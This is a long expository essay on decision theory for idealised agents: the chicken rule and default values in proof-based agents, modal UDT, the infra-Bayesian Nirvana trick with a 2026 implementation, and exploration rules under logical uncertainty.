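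The rule also gives the agent something like Nolan's impossible worlds. PA never proves that the agent doesn't take both boxes, so adding the axiom "the agent takes both boxes" to PA creates no contradiction. There is therefore a structure, called a model, in which PA's axioms and this sentence are all true. The agent's three steps work the same way in this model, and only step 1 can lead it to take both boxes. So in the model, the agent takes both boxes because the sentence "PA proves that the agent does not take both boxes" is true. To evaluate an action it won't take, the agent in effect looks at worlds where PA has proved something false. This does no harm in Newcomb's problem, where the payoff depends only on the agent's output, but it can matter if something else in the world depends on what PA proves.

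### Default values and safe actions

An agent can get the same protection without a separate rule. Benson-Tilsen's agent has no step 1. For each action, it goes down a list of utilities and records the first one the oracle confirms. Benson-Tilsen proves that what any such agent does can be predicted from the true utilities and the first entry on each list.

For each action, the agent can record only the true utility or a default value, which is the first entry on the list. PA proves the sentence with the true utility because world() is easy to read, so the agent records that utility unless the oracle confirms an earlier entry. In that case, PA proves two different utilities for the action and therefore every utility for it, so the agent records the first entry.

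If two actions have equal recorded values, the agent takes the one with the higher number. Below, one value "beats" another (written ≻) if it is larger, or if the two are equal and its action wins the tie. Let *u* be an action's true utility and *f* its default value. Action *k* *dominates* action *i* if

$$u_k \succ f_i \quad \text{and} \quad f_k \succ f_i.$$

If the agent records the default value for *i*, then *k* looks better than *i* no matter which of *k*'s two values the agent records.

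The proof that the agent never takes a dominated action generalizes the nine-line derivation for the five-and-ten problem. Suppose *k* dominates *i*, and suppose PA proves that the agent does not take *i*. The agent then records the default value for *i*, so *k* looks better and the agent does not take *i*. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent does not take *i*. The definition has to cover both values of *k* because PA can't rule out that it is inconsistent and therefore also proves that the agent does not take *k*.

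An action is *safe* if it dominates every better action and no worse action dominates it. "Better" means having higher true utility, with the same tie-break. Benson-Tilsen's theorem is that there is always exactly one safe action, and the agent takes it.

If there are only two actions, the agent takes the better one unless the worse one dominates it. Suppose the agent took the worse action even though it did not dominate. Then the agent must have recorded a default value for the better action that is lower than the worse action's true utility. Since the worse action does not dominate, its own default value must be lower still. So if PA proved that the agent does not take the worse action, the agent would record both default values and take the better action. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove that the agent does not take the worse action. But the agent does take it, and PA is sound, so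 this case is impossible.

If there are more than two actions, the safe one can be found by comparing them in pairs and keeping the winner each time. Suppose a 20-dollar bill joins the 5 and the 10, and the default values are 0 for the 5, 10 for the 10 and 5 for the 20. The 10 dominates the 20 because its true utility and its default value are both 10, which is higher than the 20's default value of 5. The 5 dominates neither of the others because its default value is too low. The 10 is therefore the safe action, and the agent does not take the 20.

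### The five-and-ten problem under different defaults

In the original problem, the agent takes the 5 only if taking the 5 dominates taking the 10. Both the 5's true utility and its default value have to beat the default value of the 10. If the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, there are nine cases:

| | Default for the 10 is 0 | Default for the 10 is 5 | Default for the 10 is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
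| Default for the 5 is 0 | Depends on the tie-break | Takes the 10 | Takes the 10 |
| Default for the 5 is 5 | Takes the 5 | Depends on the tie-break | Takes the 10 |
| Default for the 5 is 10 | Takes the 5 | Depends on the tie-break | Takes the 10 |

Treating an impossible action as worthless means setting both defaults to 0. The 5's true utility then beats the 10's default value, and the two defaults tie. If ties go to the 5, the 5 dominates and the agent takes it. If ties go to the 10, the agent takes the 10 but still records a spurious 0 for the 5. So the agent's choice between five dollars and ten depends on how someone numbered the actions.

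Now suppose the default is 10 for the 5 and 0 for the 10. The agent takes the 5 under either tie-break. It records the true value for the 5 but a spurious 0 for the 10. The high default matters only if PA is inconsistent and proves that the agent takes neither bill, a case PA cannot rule out. The agent would take the 5 in that case too, and this lets PA complete the Löbian argument.

If both defaults are 10, the agent takes the 10 whichever way it breaks ties. Suppose ties go to the 5. If PA proved that the agent does not take the 5, the agent would record a value of 10 for the 5 and take it, so PA cannot prove this if it is sound. If ties go to the 10, PA does prove that the agent does not take the 5. The agent then records a spurious 10 for the 5, which is harmless because it takes the 10 anyway.

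### Why every default has to be high

In the table, a high default value for the 10 is enough by itself. But to rely on this, a designer would have to know in advance that the 10 is the better choice, which the agent is supposed to work out. Suppose the designer knows the actions and the possible payoffs, but not which action has which payoff. Benson-Tilsen shows that the agent is then sure to get the best available result only if every default value is at least as high as every possible payoff.

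To see why, suppose action *i* has the lowest default value, and some possible payoff *y* is higher than that default. If another action *k* has true utility *y*, then *k* dominates *i*, because *k*'s true utility and default value are both higher than *i*'s default value. The agent will then never take *i*, even if *i* is worth far more than *y*.

If payoffs have no upper limit, the defaults have to be infinite, meaning a symbol that ranks above every number. If there is a largest payoff, that payoff works just as well. (The word "only" then needs a small qualification, because the action that wins every tie can safely have the second-largest payoff as its default.)

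An infinite default has the same effect as Slepnev's step 1. If PA proved that the agent does not take some action, the agent would record infinity for that action. It would then have to take that action or another with the same record, so PA would have proved something false. The infinite value serves to rule out such proofs, not to estimate what the action is worth. Because PA proves only true statements, the agent never acts on an infinite value, and the values it compares are the true ones.

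The result assumes that the payoff depends only on which action the agent's program returns, and that the world is *transparent*, meaning that PA proves the correct payoff for each action. The five-and-ten problem and Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem satisfy both assumptions. The Troll Bridge problem violates the first, because the payoff for crossing the bridge depends on why the agent crosses.

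Transparency can fail when two proof-based agents meet. Suppose two agents that follow Slepnev's three steps play the prisoner's dilemma and differ only in which action they ask about first at step 1. D-first starts with defecting, and C-first starts with cooperating. PA can't prove its own consistency, so anything it proves must also hold in the case where PA is inconsistent. An inconsistent PA proves everything, so in that case both agents would act at step 1. D-first would defect and get 3, while C-first would cooperate and get 0.

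So if PA proves any payoff for D-first's defecting, that payoff is 3, and if it proves any payoff for C-first's cooperating, that payoff is 0. Suppose D-first found a proof that defecting earns 3. It would defect, and because PA is sound, C-first would have to cooperate. But C-first would not cooperate for 0 when defecting earns it at least 1. D-first therefore finds no payoff for defecting and gives up at step 2. Two exact copies of either agent would have cooperated, so a seemingly trivial difference between the agents prevents D-first from reaching an answer.

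A commenter suggested giving an action a value of 0 if PA doesn't prove any payoff for it. Slepnev agreed that an agent that did this would work, but was uncomfortable calling it optimal in worlds where some actions have no provable payoff.

### Searching from the best outcome down

*Modal UDT*, another version of Slepnev's agent, has the same optimism without an explicit chicken rule. For a finite list of actions and outcomes, it works as follows:

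```
for each outcome, from best to worst:
    for each action, in order:
        if PA proves "if I take this action, I get this outcome", take it
if nothing has worked, take a fixed action
```

Soares and Fallenstein use the same search. If PA proved that the agent does not take some action, it would also prove that the action leads to the best outcome. The agent would find this proof in its first round, before it looked at any worse outcome. Because PA is sound, the agent could not then take that action, so it would take another one that provably leads to the best outcome. So either the agent gets the best outcome, or there is no action that PA proves the agent won't take, and every payoff the agent finds is genuine.

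In the five-and-ten problem, this search amounts to the chicken rule for the 5 if the agent checks the 5 before the 10. The agent first checks whether PA proves "if I take the 5, I get 10", which PA can prove only if it proves that the agent does not take the 5. PA does not prove the conditional, and the agent goes on to take the 10.

If the agent asks about the 10 first, something different happens. *From halting oracles to modal logic* works through an agent like this in provability logic, which adds the symbol □ for "PA proves" to the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not". Let *t* be "the agent takes the 10" and *w* be "the payoff is 10". The world makes *w* equivalent to *t*, and the agent takes the 10 if it can prove that doing so yields 10:

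$$w \leftrightarrow t, \qquad t \leftrightarrow \Box(t \rightarrow w).$$

Replacing *w* with *t* gives *t* ↔ □(*t* → *t*). PA proves that *t* implies *t*, so *t* is true and the agent takes the 10. A mechanical procedure solves equations of this kind, so a computer needs no halting oracle to work out what modal UDT does. PA also proves which action the agent takes in this example, something it could never do for Slepnev's agent with the chicken rule.

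Treating an action proved impossible as the best works only when the agent evaluates its own actions. Soares and Fallenstein's search misjudged the program that always returns Low because that program doesn't respond to the proof. A false conclusion that the best outcome will follow is harmless only if the agent it concerns would act on it and so refute it.

*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* compares modal UDT with any rival theory expressible as formulas of provability logic. Modal UDT earns at least as much as the rival if PA proves that the payoff depends only on the agent's action, and modal UDT's own proof system can prove which action the rival takes and what it earns. Modal UDT works down from the best outcome, so it either takes the rival's action or stops earlier at an outcome at least as good.

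PA alone may be too weak to prove what the rival does, but adding a strong enough axiom about PA's consistency always makes the proof possible. According to a comment under the post, Benja Fallenstein checked that the result should also hold for a version of modal UDT with the chicken rule.

The right axiom varies with the problem, and no version of modal UDT does best on every problem. For any version, one can build a problem that gives high utility for every action except the one that version takes. Utility in this problem depends only on the action, and other agents can easily get the high utility, but that version never does.

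### Whether another rule would do as well

Benson-Tilsen's corollary compares agents that differ only in the order of their lists. A more general argument covers any agent that learns about the world only by asking an oracle whether PA proves sentences of the form "if I take this action, the utility is *u*". The argument assumes that the world is transparent, that payoffs have no upper limit, and that the agent reaches a decision whatever the oracle answers. For each action, the oracle either confirms only the true utility or, if PA proves that the agent does not take the action, confirms every utility.

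In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the oracle confirmed every utility for both actions. The agent must choose an action, so say it takes the 5. Now suppose the oracle confirmed every utility for the 10 but only the true utility for the 5. If the agent takes the 5 here as well, then it takes the 5 whenever PA proves that it does not take the 10. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that the agent does not take the 10, so it takes the 5.

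This argument doesn't depend on the payoff of the 10. The agent would still take the 5 if that payoff were raised to a million. To do well in both worlds, the agent has to take the 10 when the oracle confirms everything about it, which is what the chicken rule requires.

The argument extends to any number of actions. In the simplest worlds, a table lists the payoff for each action. An agent that gets the best result in all of these worlds must apply the chicken rule to each action in turn, then take the action with the highest proved utility. It can choose only the order in which it applies the rule, and that order may depend on the utilities it has already learned.

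This seems to me the best argument for the view, because it doesn't assume that the agent was built to be optimistic. But it applies only to agents that reason about their own output. An agent that treats its own output as a placeholder also takes the 10 and needs no chicken rule, but it fails to recognize disguised copies of itself.

### The cost in self-knowledge

Benson-Tilsen is dissatisfied with the rule because the agent seems to undermine its self-knowledge. Suppose Slepnev's agent will face the five-and-ten problem tomorrow and wants to promise a friend ten dollars. It cannot prove today that it will have the money. The friend can prove it by assuming that PA is sound, so other people can predict the agent more easily than it can predict itself.

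Treating an action proved impossible as the best can cost the agent money. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the opaque box only if PA proves that the agent will take one box. If PA proved this, it would also prove that the agent does not take both boxes, and at step 1 the agent would take both. If PA is sound, it therefore has no such proof, and the box is always empty. Modal UDT does no better. If PA proved that a modal UDT agent takes one box, it would also prove that taking both boxes yields 1,001,000, the best outcome, and the agent would take both.

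The rule also looks alarming when applied to people. The person in Pruss's example is certain that they will not choose a year of torture over a doughnut. If they had a proof of this and followed the chicken rule, they would choose the torture. The defence is that someone who follows the rule and reasons soundly never has such a proof. This defence is reasonable for an agent that reasons in PA, whose soundness is hardly in doubt. It is less reassuring for an agent with a mistaken axiom or a bug in its proof checker, since a single false proof could lead it to take the worst action available.

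Benson-Tilsen also leaves open whether an agent would delete the rule from its own code if it could. The agent can't dismiss the rule as useless, because PA can't prove that it will never apply, but a simple case suggests that the agent might remove it anyway. Suppose that before the five-and-ten problem, the agent may keep its program or replace it with one that always returns 10. PA proves that the replacement will earn 10. It can't prove this about the present program, because it would then also prove that the program does not take the 5, and the rule would make the program take the 5. An agent that goes by proved payoffs therefore has a reason to replace itself, although its present program would have earned the same amount. But this replacement is possible only because the agent has already worked out that the 10 is better, so the case doesn't show that the agent would want to remove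 the rule before facing problems it hasn't solved.

*Two issues with playing chicken with the universe* raises a different objection, using an agent that pictures the number it is about to choose and never pictures any other. Without first proving anything about the agent's choice, one might prove from a scan of its brain that it will picture a 5. One could also prove that if it chose the 10, it would picture a 10. If it takes the 10, then, it pictures both numbers, and any payoff follows from that contradiction. The post concludes that the chicken rule doesn't help, because these proofs are about things correlated with the choice and not the choice itself.

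I think this objection fails against an agent with an oracle. If taking the 10 leads to a contradiction, PA proves that the agent does not take the 10, and step 1 applies whatever the proof is. The objection works against an agent that applies the rule only to sentences it has already proved. Such an agent could find a spurious payoff before it noticed the contradiction, unless its search at step 1 went far enough, as in Nesov's version with a length limit. The post's complaint that the rule removes one contradiction without explaining how to construct counterfactuals in general is harder to answer.

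Benson-Tilsen takes the corollary as weak evidence that the loss of self-knowledge may be unavoidable for agents that know every logical consequence of their beliefs. Agents that use probabilities face the same difficulty when they condition on an event with probability zero. Benson-Tilsen therefore looks to a theory of logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what follows from one's beliefs. An agent that hasn't yet worked out what it will do might reason sensibly about each action without having to threaten to refute its own proofs.

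## Infinite reward for wrong predictions, combined with worst-case choice

An agent that reasons with probabilities instead of proofs can also give an impossible branch a very high value. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and choice by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, does this for problems with a predictor. The agent assumes that it will get infinite reward if the predictor is wrong about it. It ranks policies by their worst case, and infinite reward is never the worst case if anything else can happen, so this assumption gives it no reason to try to fool the predictor.

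### Choosing by the worst case

An ordinary Bayesian agent has a list of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe. The usual learning guarantees assume that one of these hypotheses is exactly right. Kosoy and Appel think this is unrealistic, because the world contains the agent itself and may contain other agents more complex than it. Agents that predict it are a special case. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Kosoy explains that an agent cannot also predict its predictor, because it could then learn what it was about to do and do the opposite.

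An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can therefore be incomplete. Suppose the world is an endless sequence of bits, and the agent suspects that every even-numbered bit is 0 but has no idea about the others. Its hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions in which the even-numbered bits are 0. The agent may give the hypothesis as a whole a probability, but it gives none to the members of the set. It values a policy π by the member that is worst for that policy:

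$$V(\pi) = \min_{e \in E} EU(\pi, e).$$

Here *E* is the set of environments the agent considers, and *EU(π, e)* is the expected utility of following π in environment *e*. The agent follows the policy with the highest *V*. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor (Appel's username) and Vanessa call whatever picks the worst environment "Murphy". No such adversary has to exist. If the true environment is in *E*, *V* is a lower bound on the agent's expected utility, which is higher in less hostile environments.

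### Newcomb's problem with infinite reward

Each environment in the set responds to what the agent does, and not to its policy. No single environment can therefore represent a predictor that knows the policy. The agent can instead consider one environment for each prediction. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is full in one environment and empty in the other:

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes | Worst case |
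|---|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The agent takes both boxes, because the worst case of doing so is 1,000, while the worst case of taking one box is 0. But if the predictor is perfect, taking one box can't yield 0, so the agent's choice depends on the payoff of an impossible branch.

In the Nirvana trick, each environment has a hard-coded prediction of the agent's policy, and if the agent ever contradicts that prediction, it enters a state of infinite reward called Nirvana.

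| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | 1,000,000 | ∞ | 1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | ∞ | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The agent now takes one box. The predictor is fixed within each environment, but the policy affects which environment is the worst. If the agent takes one box, the worst environment is the one where the box contains the million. Kosoy told Filan that the infinite reward is consistent with everything the agent will ever observe, because a perfect predictor is never wrong.

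Benson-Tilsen's infinite default values apply to an action as a whole and serve only to rule out proofs that the agent will not take it. In the Nirvana trick, the infinite value applies to an action combined with a wrong prediction. The agent gets the action's value from the branch where the prediction is right.

The trick therefore works only if every policy has at least one branch where its reward is not infinite. Suppose a designer forgot to include the environment where the predictor expects two boxes. The only entry for taking both boxes would then be infinity, so the agent would take both and get 1,000.

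Diffractor and Vanessa also restrict the agent to deterministic policies, because the trick with infinite reward does not work for random ones. If the agent chose between one box and two by flipping a fair coin, each environment's prediction would be wrong half the time. The expected reward would be infinite in both environments, so the agent would prefer flipping the coin to taking one box. Diffractor and Vanessa therefore treat the coin as part of the environment. The agent makes a deterministic choice to use a random number generator, which may be biased, broken, or readable by a predictor.

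### The value has to fit the rule for choosing

Infinite reward is harmless here only because the agent chooses based on the worst case. The table below shows the results of other combinations in Newcomb's problem.

| Value of a wrong prediction | Rule for choosing | Value of one box | Value of both boxes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plus infinity | Worst case | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | Takes one box |
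| Minus infinity | Worst case | −∞ | −∞ | All policies tie |
| Minus infinity | Best case | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | Takes one box |
| Plus infinity | Best case | +∞ | +∞ | All policies tie |

If a wrong prediction is worth minus infinity and the agent assumes the worst case, it expects the predictor to be wrong whatever it does, so it has no reason to prefer one policy. Combining minus infinity with best-case choice mirrors the Nirvana trick and works just as well in this problem. Both versions need the infinite values. With the ordinary payoffs, an agent that assumes the best case compares 1,000,000 with 1,001,000 and takes both boxes.

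An agent that maximizes expected utility cannot value a wrong prediction at positive or negative infinity. If it assigns positive probability to a wrong prediction under both actions, both actions have the same infinite value. If it assigns zero probability, it has to multiply zero by infinity, which is undefined. It has to leave out the branch where the prediction is wrong, or give that branch a finite value.

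The value an agent should assign to an impossible branch therefore depends on how the agent chooses under uncertainty. A very large value does not affect the minimum if another branch has a smaller one, and a very small value does not affect the maximum if another branch has a larger one. A designer who changes the choice rule but keeps the same value for the impossible branch can make the agent indifferent between a million dollars and a thousand.

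The mirror image gives the same answer in Newcomb's problem, so that problem offers no reason to prefer the worst case. The reason to prefer it is that it provides a lower bound, so an agent that maximizes its worst case knows it will get at least that much on average if its hypothesis is true. From the best case, the agent would learn only how well things might go.

### How high the reward has to be

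A finite reward would be enough for Newcomb's problem. If a wrong prediction were worth 2,000, the worst cases would be 2,000 for taking one box and 1,000 for taking both, so the agent would still take one box. Any reward above 1,000 gives the right choice, and any reward of at least 1,000,000 also gives the right values.

The reward has to be much higher if the agent will probably never act in a way that tests the prediction. Suppose a predictor offers the following game. With probability 0.999, it gives the agent 1,000,000 if it has predicted that the agent would pay a fee of 100 when asked, and nothing otherwise. With probability 0.001, it asks for the fee. The agent can also turn down the game and take 5,000. Because the predictor is perfect, an agent that plays and would pay the fee can expect

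$$0.999 \times 1{,}000{,}000 - 0.001 \times 100 = 998{,}999.90.$$

Suppose a wrong prediction is worth 1,000,000, the best payoff in the game. In the environment where the predictor wrongly expects the agent to refuse the fee, the agent gets nothing with probability 0.999 and contradicts the prediction only when the predictor asks for the fee. Its expected reward there is 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000. This is its worst case, so the agent turns down the game for 5,000. If the reward is infinite instead, a probability of 0.001 makes the expected reward infinite, so this environment is no longer the worst case and the agent plays.

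Delay causes the same problem if the agent cares less about later rewards. Diffractor and Vanessa consider a version in which Nirvana gives the maximum reward of 1 at every step from then on. If the agent discounts the future by 10 per cent a step, reaching Nirvana after 50 steps is worth about half a per cent as much as reaching it now. So the worst case may still be a predictor that is wrong about something the agent will do much later.

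They describe the finite version as more elegant and more closely connected to learning theory, but limited to a smaller, though still fairly broad, class of decision problems. *Proofs Theorems 6 8 Propositions 2 3* includes a theorem that, for one such class, every policy keeps exactly the worst-case value it had in the original problem if utilities run from 0 to 1 and Nirvana counts as 1. The game with the fee must fall outside this class, because the finite reward lowers the value of its best policy from almost a million to 1,000.

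### From infinite reward to contradiction

In a later note on the introduction by Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, one of the two reports that the trick had gone from a "weird hack that happens to work" to something that follows naturally from the mathematics. Kosoy explained to Filan one way this happens. A set of probability distributions can be empty, which is a natural way to represent an event that the hypothesis rules out. The minimum over an empty set is infinity by convention, because there is nothing in the set to bring it down. The infinite reward therefore follows from assuming that nothing can happen after a wrong prediction, and the agent doesn't have to assume a state of infinite reward.

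*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* develops this idea with *contributions*, which are like probability distributions except that their numbers may add up to less than 1. For a contribution θ,

$$\sum_x \theta(x) \le 1,$$

and the missing amount is the probability of a logical contradiction. The agent measures outcomes by their loss *L*, from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst, and values a policy by the largest total loss that any contribution in its set allows:

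$$\max_{\theta} \sum_x \theta(x)\,L(x).$$

If the predictor expected one box and the agent takes both, no outcome has any probability, so the total loss is 0. This can't be the worst case, so only correct predictions matter. Taking one box has a worst-case loss of 0, and taking both has a worst-case loss of 1.

The new version still gives impossible branches a value, though it looks quite different from the old one. Missing probability adds nothing to the loss, so it has the same effect as the best possible outcome. This is equivalent to a high finite reward, and the agent would again take the 5,000 in a single round of the game with the fee.

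Repeating the game solves this problem. The chance that the predictor never asks for the fee is 99.9 per cent in one round, but less than 1 per cent over 5,000 rounds. An environment in which the predictor keeps predicting that the agent will refuse will almost certainly run into a contradiction, so its loss also disappears. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* states a theorem that covers such cases. As the agent gives more weight to future rounds, the lowest loss it can guarantee approaches the lowest loss possible in the real problem. The theorem requires a condition called pseudocausality, which fails in some problems where the predictor responds to what the agent would do after an observation the agent never makes.

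### An implementation from 2026

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first infra-Bayesian agent that learns from rewards, for simple problems in which the agent makes the same kind of choice again and again. The agent stores its beliefs as a finite list of evaluators. Each has a probability distribution μ, a weight λ and an offset *b*, and gives a reward function *f* the value

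$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b.$$

The offset keeps track of value from branches that the agent's observations have ruled out. An example from Diffractor and Vanessa shows why the agent needs it. The agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments:

- In the first, the agent gets 1 for naming the side it sees and 0 for naming the other.
- In the second, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

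The best policy is to always say "tails", which has a worst case of 0.5. Naming the side the agent sees has a worst case of only 0.25. Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent forgets about the tails branch, each answer gets 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the two answers look equally good. If it remembers that the tails branch contributed 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second, saying "heads" still has a worst case of 0.25 and saying "tails" has a worst case of 0.5, so it keeps to its original policy.

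At each step, Aryal and colleagues' agent calculates the worst-case value of every policy on a list and uses the policy with the highest value to choose an action. The environment receives both the policy and the action, so it can respond to either. The agent then updates its beliefs.

Their version of Newcomb's problem has smaller payoffs:

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
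|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | 10 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 11 | 1 |

The predictor can make mistakes. If its accuracy is α and the agent takes one box with probability *p*, it predicts one box with probability

$$q = p(2\alpha - 1) + (1 - \alpha).$$

The agent's expected reward is then 10*q* + 1 − *p*. Always taking one box earns 10α, and always taking both earns 11 − 10α. The two are equal when α is 0.55. With a perfect predictor, taking one box earns 10 and taking both earns 1. With a predictor that guesses at random, taking one box earns 5 and taking both earns 6. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy on either side of 0.55 and earned the corresponding reward.

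This implementation never uses infinite reward. Its set of evaluators can depend directly on the policy, so the designers could write the predictor's behaviour into it. The agent also knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it has nothing to learn. Any agent that maximized the same formula would have made the same choices. The result shows that the program can handle a problem in which the environment responds to its policy, but it does not test the Nirvana trick, and worst-case choice has little effect on the outcome.

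Another of their experiments is a better test of worst-case choice. The agent repeatedly chooses between two levers. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other gives the same reward with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the better lever also has some chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky, while ordinary Bayesian agents start with a prior probability that it is. The numbers below are median regrets, where regret is how much less reward an agent could expect than the best policy would have received.

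| Share of worlds that are risky | Infra-Bayesian agent | Bayesian agent with the right probability | Bayesian agent that begins with 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 9.6 | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1 per cent | 39.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Worst-case choice protected the agent from a badly wrong probability, but reduced its reward considerably when the world was almost certainly safe. The mirror image of the Nirvana trick, which uses best-case choice, would have done badly in the risky worlds. The agent would have treated every world as safe and pursued the lever with the higher reward, much as the misinformed Bayesian agent did.

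### Whether this is evidential reasoning in disguise

In Newcomb's problem, the Nirvana trick leaves the agent comparing 1,000,000 with 1,000, the same comparison an evidential decision theorist makes when certain that the prediction is right. A critic can add that the designer has already chosen which branches to ignore, so deleting them would be simpler than giving them infinite reward and then using a worst-case rule that ignores it.

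This seems right about a single round of Newcomb's problem, and the version with contradictions comes close to crossing them out. But the two theories disagree elsewhere. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* compares them on a problem called XOR blackmail. A house has a 1 per cent chance of termites, which would cost its owner 1,000,000. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict the owner, sends a letter asking for 1,000 only if exactly one of these statements is true:

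- There are no termites, and the owner will pay.
- There are termites, and the owner will not pay.

An infra-Bayesian agent who gets the letter refuses to pay. Termites are equally likely whether its policy is to pay or to refuse, and a policy of paying costs 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990 on average, while a policy of refusing costs 10,000. Under evidential decision theory, an owner who gets the letter should pay, because paying is evidence that there are no termites. Causal decision theory also implies refusing here, though it implies taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

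In counterfactual mugging, a predictor flips a fair coin and asks the agent for 100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent 10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950. Once the coin has landed heads, an agent following either evidential or causal decision theory keeps the 100, since paying can no longer benefit it. The infra-Bayesian agent pays, because it chose its policy before the flip and still counts the value of the tails branch.

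These answers agree with updateless decision theory, so a critic could say that the trick only restates policy selection. Kosoy's main reply is that a learning agent has to find out how its world works, whereas evidential and causal decision theory usually start from a description of the problem that the agent already accepts. The usual hypotheses in reinforcement learning describe only how the world responds to actions. "The predictor knows my policy" doesn't have this form, so the Nirvana trick translates it into "if I contradict the prediction, I get infinite reward", which describes a response to an action.

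Kosoy told Filan that an agent with this hypothesis that plays the same game repeatedly will converge to the payoff that updateless decision theory recommends, if the game is pseudocausal. Ordinary learners lack this guarantee. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 result by James Bell and others about learners that estimate the value of each action. When the environment responds to their policy, these learners can settle only on policies that still look best once the environment expects them, and other policies may earn more.

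This reply gives the theory a purpose beyond relabelling the cells in a table. But the guarantee holds only if the agent starts with a suitable hypothesis about the predictor, and only after many rounds. An agent that faces a predictor once still needs its designer to specify which predictions are impossible.

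## The view that unlikely actions should earn a graded bonus

Giving impossible branches an infinite reward requires a sharp line between what can and cannot happen. A proof-based agent has such a line, because PA either proves that the agent will not take an action or does not. Other reasoners have only degrees of confidence, even about what a program returns. An agent analysing its own code might give "I will take the 10" a probability of 0.3, and later 0.002. For an agent with this logical uncertainty, an impossible action is one with probability zero, and one proposal is to give each action a bonus that grows as its probability falls.

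### Dividing by a small probability

An action's conditional expected utility, *E(U | a)*, is 0/0 when the action has probability zero, but it becomes unreliable well before then. In the five-and-ten problem, the value of taking the 10 is

$$E(U \mid \text{10}) = 10 \times \frac{\Pr(\text{take the 10 and get 10})}{\Pr(\text{take the 10})},$$

if the only other possible payoff is 0. Suppose the agent's estimate of the numerator is too low by 0.001. If it gives taking the 10 a probability of 0.5, the error lowers the value by 0.02. If it gives taking the 10 a probability of 0.002, the same error lowers the value by 5, and the ten-dollar bill looks no better than the five.

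In a discussion of Alex Mennen's *An approach to the Agent Simulates Predictor problem*, Kosoy made the general point that, under logical uncertainty, conditional expectations become less and less stable as the probability of the condition approaches zero. This is awkward for a decision maker because actions that look bad become unlikely, and the agent estimates the value of unlikely actions badly.

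### Rules that keep every action possible

The probabilistic version of the chicken rule makes the agent take any action to which it assigns probability zero. An agent with accurate beliefs about itself therefore gives every action a positive probability, so every conditional expectation is defined. But the agent can still give an action a probability of one in a trillion, which doesn't trigger the rule and leaves the estimate of that action's value worthless.

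A threshold rule covers that case by having the agent take any action whose probability is below, say, 1 per cent. But an agent following this rule in the five-and-ten problem can't accurately predict whether it will take the 5. If it assigns that action a probability below 1 per cent, it takes the 5, and if it assigns 1 per cent or more, it takes the 10, either because the 10 is worth more or because the 10 has fallen below the threshold. Over a long series of similar problems, its estimate could hover around 1 per cent, with the agent taking the 5 whenever the estimate falls below that. The rule also ignores the stakes, so the agent would take a disastrous action about as often as a slightly inferior one.

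Random exploration avoids the trouble with self-prediction. With some small probability, the agent ignores its calculations and picks an action at random. If it explores 1 per cent of the time and has two actions, it takes the 5 half a per cent of the time, which it can predict accurately, and loses 2.5 cents on average. The loss is much larger if a third action is worth −1,000 dollars, since the agent then takes that action once in 300 choices and loses more than 3 dollars on average.

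Exploration can also give the wrong values when the world contains a predictor that cannot tell when the agent explores, as Nisan points out in *An environment for studying counterfactuals*. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem normally takes both boxes. The predictor expects this and leaves the opaque box empty, so when the agent occasionally explores by taking only that box, it gets 0. Taking one box looks worse, and the agent keeps taking both. If the agent normally takes one box, the predictor fills it, so exploring by taking both yields 1,001,000 and the agent switches to taking both. Slepnev raised the same difficulty about random slips that carry no information about the prediction.

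A commenter under Nisan's post called exploration a hack, arguing that good decisions should not require a trembling hand. An agent that hasn't finished thinking is already somewhat uncertain about what it will do, because it could still find a good argument for any option. Another commenter asked why, then, nearly all algorithms explore when solving the multi-armed bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses among levers with unknown payoffs. The reply was that pulling a lever early provides information for later rounds, whereas exploration in a one-off choice only makes the conditional probabilities well defined. Nisan agreed that exploration is a hack but was content to rely on it for now, since where an agent's open-mindedness comes from seemed a separate question from how it should form counterfactuals.

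### A predictor weaker than the agent

Mennen was working on Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem that Slepnev had posted in 2011. In it, the predictor has less computing power than the agent, and the agent can run the predictor's entire program. An agent that does this learns what is in the opaque box before it chooses. Taking both boxes then yields 1,000 more than taking one, so it takes both. The predictor can't run the agent's whole calculation, but it can work out that an agent of this type will take both, so it leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets less than it would have with less computation.

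Proof-based agents have the same difficulty. In orthonormal's *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, the agent's formal system proves that taking one box yields 0 but not that it yields a million. The agent's system also can't prove that the predictor's system is consistent. Orthonormal found the lopsided result worrying, even though one could argue that an agent in such doubt is right to take both boxes.

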